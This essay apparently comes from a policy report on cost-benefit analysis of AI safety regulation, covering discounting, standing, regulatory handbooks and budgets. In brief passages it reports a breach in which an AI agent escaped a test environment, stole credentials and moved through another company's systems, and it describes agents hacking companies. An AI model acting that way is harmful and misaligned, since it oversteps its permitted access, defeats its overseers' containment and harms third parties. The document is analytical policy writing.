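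Finally, the money might save more lives elsewhere. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends charities that save a life for roughly $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. A billion dollars could therefore save about 200,000 lives. A billion dollars of AI safety work would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 40,000 to save as many in expectation. By Jones's standard, which counts only Americans, a cut of about 1 in 3.4 million would be enough.

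This matters for a donor who can choose freely between the two. Governments rarely face that choice, and the same comparison would count against most of what rich countries spend on road safety or hospitals at home. The best charities also couldn't keep saving lives for $5,000 each if they had hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. But AI safety does compete with other ways to protect the same people, such as preparing for pandemics, so a safety project may not be the best use of the money even if it is worth more than it costs.

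### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

Better estimates could start with specific disasters instead of a single probability of doom. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. An agency would combine the underwriters' estimates with estimates based on real events, publish the results and repeat the process with new stories.

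The US government already does part of this for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. With this much detail, underwriters can estimate medical costs and lost business, and safety staff can see which steps they might block.

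Suppose underwriters price three stories as follows:

| Imagined disaster | Estimated frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once in 200 years | $2 billion | $10 million |
| B | Once in 1,000 years | $50 billion | $50 million |
| C | Once in 10,000 years | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The total is $160 million a year. An analyst who looked only at past events would put it at zero. One who, after a little casual thought, listed only a fifth of these dangers would still leave out $128 million.

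There is some evidence that naming a danger helps insurers price it. Trout reviewed insurance against cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that insurers did reasonably well with dangers they had recognised, even when the probabilities were uncertain, and very badly with those they hadn't considered. Life insurers, for example, include pandemics in their models and coped fairly well with Covid-19. In 2017, US cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of premiums in claims, despite two major attacks. But their policies exclude many catastrophes, so this record is weaker evidence of how they would handle the largest losses.

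Estimates of imagined disasters can't be checked against real outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimates, but their basic model assumes these average out to zero. If all underwriters overestimate the danger because the stories are vivid, consulting more underwriters won't help. Stories can also overlap, so the total counts the same disaster twice, and they will miss some dangers that nobody thinks of. The method also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes Weitzman's most extreme case.

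Real incidents can test parts of a catastrophe scenario. The Hugging Face breach showed that an AI agent could escape a test environment, steal credentials and move through another company's systems. An underwriter pricing a scenario that begins with those steps now knows they are possible, but would still have to judge how likely such a breach is to lead to a trillion-dollar loss.

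## Do foreigners and future generations count?

Jones valued only American lives when he calculated how much to spend on preventing extinction. If he had given everyone in the world the same value, the loss would have been about 24 times larger. He also gave no weight to people who haven't been born yet, who could eventually far outnumber everyone alive today. Calculating how much these choices change the answer doesn't settle which choice is right.

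### Who decides who has standing

Whittington and MacRae described four ways to get standing in a cost-benefit analysis. Some people take part in the decision, as voters do. Analysts can also count the preferences of people who don't take part, for example by asking foreign users what a model is worth to them. They can count the welfare of people who can't express preferences, such as babies. Finally, a representative can speak for people who didn't choose that representative, as an official might for people who will be born in 2100. Whittington and MacRae suggested involving a wider range of experts, or having experts work with politicians, but they didn't expect this to resolve every case.

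Later writers looked for a firmer rule. In *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, Trumbull (1990) tried to settle particular cases using the values that cost-benefit analysis assumes. In *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, Zerbe (1991) replied that standing is a question about rights, so analysts should look to the law.

Zerbe's approach explains why few analysts would count a fraudster's loss when a model refuses to help, since nobody has a legal right to commit fraud. It helps less with new AI laws, because governments often want the analysis to decide whether people should have a new right. When California considered letting people opt out of automated decisions, they had no general right to do so, and existing law couldn't settle how much their interest in that right should count.

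### The price of a tonne of carbon

US climate policy shows how much standing can matter. The social cost of carbon is the harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads around the world, so a tonne emitted in Ohio does most of its damage in other countries.

GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020) compares two official estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, $50 when the government counted damage worldwide and $7 when it counted only damage in the United States. Both figures came from the same economic models and used the same 3% discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future losses. Suppose a rule costs $300 million and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions. Its climate benefit is $500 million if worldwide damage counts and $70 million if only domestic damage does, so the benefit exceeds the cost only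 when damage abroad is included.

The government used global values under President Obama, domestic ones in President Trump's first term, and global ones again under President Biden. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a higher global value of $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030. EPA warns in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) that even this is probably too low, because the models leave out many kinds of damage.

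Domestic estimates have grown too. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, most of whom work at the EPA but wrote in their own names, updated *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) in October 2026. Estimates from three existing models of the damage to Americans from a tonne emitted in 2030 are $21, $24 and $36. When Kopits and colleagues instead combined studies of national income with deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke, they got $46 to $99. They still left out what Americans lose when climate damage abroad interrupts trade or causes wars, although even a purely domestic estimate should include those losses.

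| Estimate | Whose damage it counts | Discount rate | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier official value, via GAO, 2020 emissions | Everyone's | 3% | $50 |
| Official value in 2020, via GAO, 2020 emissions | Americans' | 3% | $7 |
| EPA in 2023, 2030 emissions | Everyone's | 2% at first | $230 |
| Kopits and colleagues, 2030 emissions | Americans' | 2% at first | $46–99 |
| Federal policy since May 2025 | Almost nobody's | None | None |

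The last row comes from a White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. In it, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more, and to put a money value on emissions in few cases, if any. He reasoned that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public.

Estimates of the damage are uncertain. Most of the studies of national income that Kopits and colleagues compared imply $10 to $65 a tonne, but one implies $1,000. None of them supports zero, which is the value implied by leaving the damage out. Leaving it out also ignores Americans' own losses along with foreigners'. In 2008, a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule that left out the value of cutting emissions, saying that value was "certainly not zero".

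The policy soon affected a major decision, the proposed repeal of carbon limits on power plants. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the analysis for the proposal put no money value on climate damage. The EPA finalized most of the repeal on September 14, 2026, and EPA (2026) estimates that it will save up to $310 billion. About 1.3 billion tonnes of extra emissions would cancel that saving if climate damage is valued at $230 a tonne, or about 13 billion tonnes if it is valued at $24. *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026) reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued to stop the repeal.

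### AI sales and AI harm abroad

A national estimate of an AI rule can go wrong in a similar way. It counts the foreign sales a domestic developer loses, because the developer's owners and staff are at home, but leaves out the harm the rule prevents abroad. For example, an American estimate of what OpenAI's monitoring costs would include all the computing. If the monitoring prevented another breach like the one in Australia, the estimate would leave out the work this saved the Australian government.

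Suppose the United States requires a safeguard that costs an American developer $8 million in computing and staff. The developer also loses $6 million in profit to a foreign rival:

| In $ million | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computing and staff | −8 | −8 |
| Developer's profit lost on foreign sales | −6 | −6 |
| Foreign rival's extra profit | not counted | +6 |
| Foreign users' lost use | not counted | −5 |
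| Avoided losses in the United States | +10 | +10 |
| Avoided losses abroad | not counted | +12 |
| Result | −4 | +9 |

The safeguard looks like a loss to the United States but is a gain for the world. Counting effects worldwide doesn't always favour safety, though. If foreign users lost $20 million instead of $5 million, the safeguard would be a net loss of $6 million for the world.

By contrast, a strict rule can look too cheap to a country that buys its AI from abroad. Suppose a small country requires the same safeguard, which prevents $2 million of losses there and costs local users $1 million in lost use. By its own count, the country gains $1 million. That count omits the foreign developer's $8 million cost unless the developer raises its prices or leaves the market.

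It isn't always clear which costs are domestic. If foreigners own 30% of the American developer's shares, they bear about $1.8 million of the $6 million in lost profit. A strict domestic estimate should leave out that $1.8 million, but an analyst who counts all losses to "American companies" will include it.

### The case for each boundary

The main argument for a domestic boundary is that a government answers to its own citizens. As Dobes explains, the usual reasoning is that an analysis should count the benefits to people who pay for a project through their taxes. Foreigners also have their own governments to look after them. And valuing everyone equally would require a rich country to send much of its health budget abroad, which few voters would accept.

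The tax argument is weaker for AI safety rules than for roads or hospitals. Companies pay for most safeguards and may recover the money from customers around the world. If paying for a measure gives someone standing, an Australian business that pays more for an American model because of that measure has some standing too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives two arguments for counting climate damage worldwide that don't depend on generosity. Harm abroad can spread to Americans, and other countries may cut emissions if the United States does. Both arguments could apply to AI. A model that helps someone start a pandemic in one country endangers people everywhere, and an AI agent can attack a company on another continent as easily as one nearby.

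Reciprocity can make a safeguard worthwhile even for countries that count only their own citizens. Suppose ten countries each have one AI developer. Adopting the safeguard costs a country $3 billion and prevents $1 billion of losses in each of the ten countries. Acting alone, a country that counts only its own citizens will reject it, because it would pay $3 billion for a $1 billion benefit. But if all ten adopt it, each pays $3 billion and avoids $10 billion of losses.

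The argument fails if the other nine do nothing, because the country that went first is then $2 billion worse off. That country breaks even if two others follow, and comes out ahead only if at least three do. Supporters of domestic values doubt that other countries will fully reciprocate. A government can reduce this risk by making its rule depend on what others do, for example through a treaty, though it would need a way to check that they comply.

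Under both arguments, foreigners count only because what happens to them, or what their governments do, affects citizens. Someone who thinks that a death in Nairobi matters as much as one in Chicago has a moral reason to use the global boundary even if no other country reciprocates.

### Discounting future losses

Future people usually have some standing in official analyses, but discounting can reduce it to almost nothing. Analysts convert a future loss into its present value, the amount that would matter equally today:

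present value = future loss / (1 + discount rate)^years

At a rate of 3%, a $1 trillion loss in 50 years is worth $1 trillion / 1.03^50, or about $228 billion now. US guidance has recommended 3% and 7% at some times and 2% at others, with very different results:

| Discount rate | $1 trillion loss in 5 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $906 billion | $372 billion | $138 billion |
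| 3% | $863 billion | $228 billion | $52 billion |
| 7% | $713 billion | $34 billion | $1.2 billion |

People discount future costs partly because they prefer to have money sooner and partly because money can earn a return. If someone invested $34 billion at 7% after inflation, it would grow to $1 trillion in 50 years, enough to compensate people for a $1 trillion loss at that time. That reasoning works for damaged buildings if someone actually invests the money, but it works badly for deaths because money can't compensate the dead. At a 3% discount rate, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing about 370 deaths 200 years from now.

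Refusing to discount at all also leads to strange results, since a benefit of $1 a year that lasted forever would justify any cost today. Some discounting seems hard to avoid, but uncertainty about the right rate is a good reason to use low rates for the distant future. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The present value of the $1 trillion loss in 50 years is then $608 billion or $34 billion, which averages $321 billion. A single rate of about 2.3%, well below the 4% average of the two, gives the same present value. For this reason, EPA used discount rates that fall over time.

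The discount rate matters less for near-term dangers. If an AI catastrophe might happen within five years, using 7% instead of 2% reduces the present value of the harm by only about a fifth. The rate matters far more if the analyst also counts people who would have lived centuries later.

### Shulman and Thornley on people alive now

Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction is worth almost any cost because of all the people who would live in the future if humanity survived. This view is known as strong longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need it to justify spending much more than they do on preventing catastrophes.

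They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. Together, these risks give Americans alive today an average chance of about 1% of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

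Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of protective measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these would cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points:

0.055% × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

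181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses. The last line assumes that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. With a 3% discount rate, $11.8 million per life and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

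The result depends mostly on the assumption that the measures cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the measures cut the risk by only 0.05 points, their benefit to Americans alive today would be about $259 billion, and they would fail the test on the cautious assumptions. To pass, they would need to cut the risk by about 0.08 points.

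The package's itemised costs also come to about $320 billion, of which more than 90% is for protection against pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The package could therefore be worth its cost because of the pandemic measures, even if the AI spending achieved nothing. Still, on the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 52,000, which by Ord's estimate is about 0.2% of the danger from AI over the decade.

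This supports paying for safety research, but it doesn't show that a delay or a strict law is worthwhile. The $400 billion is government spending and doesn't include the losses to users who go without a better model or patients who wait longer for a cure. Counting only people now alive can even favour speed, as Bostrom argues, because some of them would die during a delay.

### Why voters would reject a longtermist standard

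Counting future people equally would change the result far more than any of these adjustments. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 1,000 future lives on average. At $7 million each and with no discounting, those lives are worth $7 billion. If only the 330 million Americans alive today count, the same cut is worth about $2.3 million.

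A government that used this standard would keep finding expensive projects that met it. Shulman and Thornley's examples are paying researchers high salaries to stop working on risky technologies, and building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To pay for these, the government would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think voters would remove any government that tried this.

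They also argue that the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each new measure reduces the risk left for the next one to remove. In one example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points, and then halving the other removes only another 0.25.

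This is plausible for pandemic monitoring but less certain for AI. If the most effective protection turned out to be a pause of many years, it might greatly reduce the risk of extinction but still fail the ordinary test, because people alive now would lose so much. The two standards would then support very different policies. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how large the gap would be.

A longtermist can also object that a policy's unpopularity doesn't show that it is wrong. Unborn people can't vote, so a standard based on what today's voters will pay is bound to favour today's voters. In response, Shulman and Thornley propose persuading people to care more about future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges. Future people would still have no standing of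 their own under this approach, and would benefit only as far as living people chose to be generous.

### Poorer people and AI systems

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it. But losing $1,000 hurts someone who earns $20,000 a year much more than it hurts a shareholder who earns $200,000. A common adjustment weights each loss in inverse proportion to income, so the poorer person's dollar counts ten times as much. Suppose a safeguard costs these shareholders $10 million and saves these workers $3 million in losses to fraud. Its costs exceed its benefits by $7 million without weights, but it passes with them because the workers' $3 million counts as $30 million.

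Weights can also count against a safeguard. If a chatbot stops answering legal questions, people who can't afford a lawyer may lose the most. Many economists prefer to leave weights out and let governments help poorer people through taxes and benefits, which may cost less than distorting every safety rule. That works only if governments do so. Choosing weights is also an ethical decision, and Whittington and MacRae listed it among the problems of standing.

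They also listed nonhuman entities, which could one day include AI systems. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare are in some tension, because safety measures such as surveillance, deception and altering a system's values would raise ethical questions if used on humans or animals. If AI systems can be harmed, every published cost estimate leaves out the harm these measures do to them. Sceptics reply that today's systems have no experiences, and that a model's descriptions of its feelings are weak evidence because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. If they are right, giving AI systems standing would inflate the estimated cost of safety by counting harm to systems that can't suffer. A developer may run millions of copies of a model, so giving each copy even a small weight could make their combined interests outweigh those of the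 people the safeguard protects.

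## What do the rules of impact assessment require?

Governments have answered many of these questions about standing for their own analysts. They publish handbooks on regulatory impact assessment, the official analysis of a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. Analysts who follow these handbooks count effects on far more people than most published figures for AI safety include. But governments also use budgets for regulation that count only some of the costs.

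In the United States, an agency writes the assessment and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it. OIRA is part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and had 58 full-time staff in 2025. Its handbook is Circular A-4.

### The steps of an assessment

The American, European and British handbooks set out much the same steps. Suppose a government wants to make developers monitor every AI agent that can connect to outside computer networks.

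The analyst first explains what problem the rule would solve and why the market won't solve it. In this case, a developer doesn't pay for most of the damage when its agent breaks into another company's systems.

The next step is to choose a baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. If six of ten developers already monitor their agents and would continue to do so, the rule costs only what the other four would spend, and prevents only breaches by those four companies' agents. The choice is harder when a new statute orders an agency to write the rule. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, told agencies to use the world before the statute as their main baseline. The assessment then shows the cost of the whole law, including parts the agency could not change.

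The analyst also has to compare alternatives. Suppose a light version of the monitoring rule costs $60 million a year and prevents $150 million in expected losses, while a strict version costs $100 million and prevents $170 million. Both are worth more than they cost, but the strict version costs $40 million more and prevents only $20 million more in expected losses, so the light version is better.

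The analyst next counts the costs and benefits to everyone with standing. These include the cost of the developers' computing, the delay to users whose agents become slower, and the benefit to companies that agents might otherwise have broken into. An analyst who followed the handbook couldn't count only the developer's costs, as OpenAI's 20% figure does.

Transfers, such as a fine that a developer pays, belong in a separate table, but the paperwork around them counts as a cost. This convention can make a rule look pointless when its purpose is to move money. In October 2026, The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced a proposal by Greg Leiserson of New York University's Tax Law Center to stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for rules on taxes and benefit programmes, which often have that purpose. A fund to compensate victims of AI accidents would raise the same difficulty.

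When an effect has no reliable money value, the analyst must describe it, explain why it has none, and judge how much it matters. This step is easy to abuse. In January 2026, the EPA issued a rule on pollution from gas turbines that gave businesses' costs and savings in dollars but described the health effects only in words, because the agency considered the estimates too uncertain. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) calls this a substantial departure from 30 years of EPA practice. An agency writing AI rules could likewise give the compliance cost in dollars and describe the risk of catastrophe only in words.

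Finally, the analyst shows how uncertain the results are. For American rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls for a formal analysis of probabilities. After some years, the government should check whether the rule worked as predicted.

Agencies often fall short of these requirements. Graham and Noe's *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026) cites a survey of 106 major American rules from 2010 to 2013, only two of which had fully quantified costs and benefits.

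Many rules never need a full assessment. In the United States, the requirement starts when a rule's effect on the economy reaches $100 million a year. President Biden raised this to $200 million, and President Trump reversed the change. On cost alone, the proposed reporting rule for large AI developers was far below either threshold, since even a critic's high estimate was about $12 million a year.

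### Circular A-4 from 2003 to 2026

The 2003 version of the circular focused mainly on effects on Americans but also let agencies report effects abroad. It instructed them to show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%.

OIRA replaced the earlier Circular A-4 in November 2023. The new version used a single discount rate of 2% but allowed lower rates for the distant future. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that it also recommended a global point of view and weights that count a poorer person's dollar more heavily. Agencies could leave out the national total if it was impractical to estimate. These changes would have made many AI safety rules look better, since much of the harm those rules prevent could happen abroad or decades from now.

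Experts disagreed about the details. Most of the eight peer reviewers wanted agencies to show more than one discount rate, according to Graham and Noe. Cordes, one of the reviewers, supported a revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

The new version lasted little more than a year. On January 31, 2025, Trump ordered OMB in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) to withdraw it and bring back the 2003 text, which American agencies have used since then. A separate order extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had been exempt. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave them until April 21, 2025 to comply fully.

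Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, expect a future version to require several discount rates and separate national and global totals for climate rules. Separate totals would also suit AI rules, because readers could see when a rule is worthwhile only if harm abroad is counted.

### The European and British handbooks

The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines, adopted in 2021, cover the Commission's proposals for new laws as well as more detailed rules. Analysts must identify the significant economic, social and environmental effects and say who bears them, including people in other countries if the effects there are significant. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks their drafts.

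British departments follow the Treasury's Green Book, which covers all kinds of public spending and policy, and the Better Regulation Framework, which sets out when a new regulation needs an assessment. The Green Book deals mainly with effects on people in the UK.

| Handbook | Effects abroad | Yearly discount rate | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 text (in force) | Optional, with the main emphasis on Americans | 3% and 7% | No special method; probability analysis for the largest rules |
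| US, 2023 text (withdrawn) | Included | 2%, lower for the distant future | Analysts could allow for people's dislike of risk |
| EU, 2021 | Included if significant | 3% | General guidance on risk and precaution |
| UK, Green Book (2022 edition) | Reported separately | 3.5%, falling after 30 years | A fixed allowance in the discount rate |

All four handbooks include losses to third parties within the country, but none gives a detailed method for valuing a small chance of a very large disaster.

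The Green Book's approach to catastrophe is odd for assessing AI safety measures. Its 3.5% discount rate includes about 1 percentage point for the chance that some devastating event wipes out a policy's benefits or changes them unpredictably, so the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to give the future less weight. A policy that made such an event less likely should make every other long-term project more valuable, but the Green Book keeps the allowance fixed, so an analyst has to estimate that benefit separately or leave it out.

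### Budgets that count only costs

Trump's order of January 2025 also created a budget for regulation. When an agency issues a significant rule that imposes costs, it has to repeal or loosen ten existing ones, and the savings must cover the new rule's cost. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of each agency's rule changes had to be "significantly less than zero". After that, OMB sets each agency a yearly limit. The order's stated aim was to reduce "private expenditures required to comply with Federal regulations".

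The budget omits the harm that rules prevent. Under Clark's guidance, the savings from a repeal are whatever agencies have traditionally counted as costs, and they have traditionally counted avoided harm as a benefit. But if a repeal lets people make or buy something that was forbidden, the savings include the value to buyers and the profit to sellers.

Suppose a mandatory waiting period for new AI models costs users $300 million a year in lost benefits and developers $100 million in lost profit, and prevents $500 million in expected losses. Repealing it would appear in the budget as a saving of $400 million, although society would be $100 million a year worse off. Unusually, this budget includes users' losses, which developers' figures leave out, but it omits the expected losses to the people whom the waiting period protects.

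The budget also treats rules as permanent unless an agency gives a specific and credible reason not to. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* values a cost of $200 million a year at $2.9 billion, by assuming it lasts forever and discounting it at 7%. If an AI safeguard would be obsolete after five years, its cost at the same rate is about $820 million, so an agency that did not justify a shorter period would overstate the cost more than threefold.

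The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026), a think tank's running count, lists 57 deregulatory rules in 2026 with total savings of $1.1 trillion, and ten regulatory rules costing about $45.7 billion. Nearly all of the savings come from the EPA's decision to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle emission limits that depended on it. Because the savings figure is a count of costs, it doesn't subtract any climate damage.

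Officials and critics disagree about how much the budget changes. Clark wrote that it has no effect on how agencies consider benefits, and pointed out that Executive Order 12866, which has required agencies to weigh benefits against costs since 1993, remains in force. Fraas and colleagues reply that the budget effectively replaces that test with a comparison of costs and savings. Formally, a new rule has to pass both tests, so a rule with large benefits can still fail the budget's test.

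The first test has become weaker for repeals. OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* lets agencies do less to comply with several older orders when they deregulate, on the grounds that those orders were not written for deregulation. Fraas and colleagues report that the memo also drops requirements for regulatory analysis. They also report that it normally allows 14 days to review repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face and 28 days to review other repeals.

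Some AI rules might be exempt from the budget, because national security rules are. For a rule to qualify, the agency needs a cost-benefit analysis showing that better security is the rule's main direct benefit. OIRA must also agree that the usual public procedure, or the budget itself, would be impracticable or against the public interest. A rule to stop models from helping with biological weapons might qualify, but a rule on software that rejects job applicants almost certainly wouldn't.

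### The British and European versions

Britain used a similar measure for years, the equivalent annual net direct cost to business. Suppose a rule costs companies £30 million at the start and £5 million a year for ten years. At a 3.5% discount rate, that is equivalent to about £8.5 million a year. The figure would be the same if the rule also saved households £20 million a year in fraud losses.

From 2015, the law required British governments to set a target based on this measure. Parliament abolished the requirement in 2023, and under the revised Better Regulation Framework, departments are asked to report effects on households and on society's total welfare as well as those on business. The government still set a goal for business costs alone in 2025, when it promised to cut businesses' administrative costs by 25%.

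The European Commission has a milder policy called "one in, one out". When a proposal adds to the burdens on businesses and citizens, the Commission tries to remove similar burdens in the same policy area. The proposal still needs a full assessment that includes its benefits.

### Why some governments cap costs

Supporters of these budgets argue that regulators underrate the burdens they impose because an agency's staff believe in its mission and don't pay the compliance bills. Graham and Noe borrow the phrase "tunnel vision" from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, to describe officials who pursue one goal until they do more harm than good.

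Benefits are also easier to exaggerate than costs, as California's forecast of avoided cybercrime showed. That mistake would not have affected a limit on costs. Such a limit also gives agencies a reason to look for old rules that no longer do much good.

These are good arguments for checking benefits more carefully and for some limit on total costs. They don't justify a limit of zero or less, which can block a worthwhile rule because the agency has nothing suitable to repeal. If a new AI rule costs $70 million a year and prevents $200 million in losses, blocking it costs society $130 million a year. Allowing it can be worse if the agency offsets its cost by repealing ten rules that together cost $75 million a year and prevent $250 million in losses. The budget then shows a saving of $5 million a year, but society is $45 million a year worse off.

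A new AI agency would have particular difficulty because it would have no old rules to repeal, though it could ask OMB to let it use another agency's savings. An AI office inside an existing department would have an easier time, since Clark's guidance treats each cabinet department as a single agency.

### Livermore on risks that nobody regulates

Better handbooks and fairer budgets would still affect only the rules that agencies propose. In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), the law professor Michael Livermore argued that this is the main weakness in how the American government handles catastrophic risk, and that the problem is more about procedure than method. An agency decides to write a rule for legal and political reasons, then analyses it, and OIRA reviews it only after that. If no agency proposes a rule, nobody has to compare the cost of acting with the cost of doing nothing.

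The courts have the same bias. Companies can challenge a rule, but people who want one have little recourse. They can petition an agency, but judges rarely overturn a refusal. Judges can also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, though Livermore says that power has almost no practical effect.

This wouldn't matter if agencies always wanted to regulate too much, because they would propose every rule they could and OIRA would remove the bad ones. Livermore considers this view of agencies a caricature. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads try to enlarge their budgets and powers, but Livermore replies that their pay barely depends on either, and that larger powers bring more controversy. Some heads want their agencies to shrink.

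He gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophes. Responsibility is often unclear, and in 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Most of the people at risk are foreigners or not yet born, so they can't vote. And people find small probabilities hard to think about. An asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year seems negligible to a politician, but over 50,000 years the chance is about 5%.

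Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would order it, OIRA would run it with a group drawn from other agencies, and the public would comment at least once. The reviewers would list catastrophic risks and look for responses whose benefits exceed their costs, which could include research funding and new laws as well as regulations. After working through the backlog, the government would repeat the exercise regularly. The reviewers would use ordinary cost-benefit criteria rather than a rule of avoiding danger whatever the cost. Livermore thought such a rule might look like a departure from OIRA's purpose.

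OIRA has done something similar before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" suggesting action, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, agencies searched their existing rules and found several hundred possible changes, with projected net savings of billions of dollars. Livermore admits that nobody knows whether the agencies could have spent that time better.

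Since 2025, the White House has again been telling agencies what to look for, but this time it wants existing rules to repeal or change. Trump gave agencies 60 days to list them, including any that significantly and unjustifiably impede innovation. Agencies could use much the same process to list serious risks that no rule covers.

Livermore's diagnosis is convincing but incomplete, because a review's method also affects its results. A review that discounted at 7% and left out harm abroad would find fewer worthwhile measures against AI risks than one that used the 2023 handbook. OIRA would also need more money and staff, as Livermore says. Since the review would depend on a president's order, the next president could cancel it, as Trump cancelled the 2023 circular.

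### Could review stop a rule on frontier AI?

In early 2024, cost-benefit review looked unlikely to stop a rule on the most advanced AI models. About 6% of the rules sent to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) were withdrawn, and OIRA rejected fewer than 1%. Many assessments were too superficial to affect the rule, since agencies often wrote them after the rule itself. OIRA could still weaken a rule, especially a technical one with a detailed assessment, but not easily if the president wanted the rule.

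Almost every major rule is challenged in court, and about 30% of challenged rules fail. But judges mostly look for procedural mistakes or misuse of the agency's powers, and they usually accept a cost-benefit analysis if the agency explains its choices. They have upheld a rule meant to help prevent financial crises even though the agency described the benefits only in words. This is encouraging for AI rules, whose benefits are similarly hard to measure.

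In June 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Graham and Noe argue that this makes cost-benefit analysis necessary. When a law tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", they expect judges to ask whether the agency's rule does more good than harm, unless the law forbids considering costs.

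In 2023, a federal appeals court struck down a rule requiring GPS trackers on fishing boats because its small benefits didn't justify the expense and loss of privacy. In 2026, a Texas judge struck down an FTC rule on reporting planned mergers, partly because the agency hadn't adequately shown that the rule's benefits were reasonable in relation to its costs. A duty to monitor AI agents could face the same objection, because companies would pay for monitoring every year to prevent an accident that might never have happened anyway.

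It is too early to say how far other judges will go. Graham and Noe want courts to rely more on cost-benefit analysis, so their prediction is partly a recommendation. But an agency writing AI rules now has more reason to put even a rough figure on the harm it hopes to prevent, though it gets no credit for doing so under the cost budget.

### Laws that need no assessment

Congress doesn't have to compare costs and benefits before it passes a law. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would do to the federal budget and reports whether the bill would impose large costs on companies, but it doesn't normally put a dollar value on the harm a bill would prevent.

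The same AI policy can therefore face different requirements depending on whether Congress or a department sets its details. If Congress wrote the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed directly into a law, nobody would have to assess it first. If Congress let a department choose the length, the department would normally have to send its rule to OIRA, assess it if the effects were large enough, and offset its cost unless an exemption applied. If the law set a deadline for the rule, the department could issue it before finding the offsets but would still have to find them. A federal AI bill can change these requirements by exempting the rules made under it or by requiring its own analysis.

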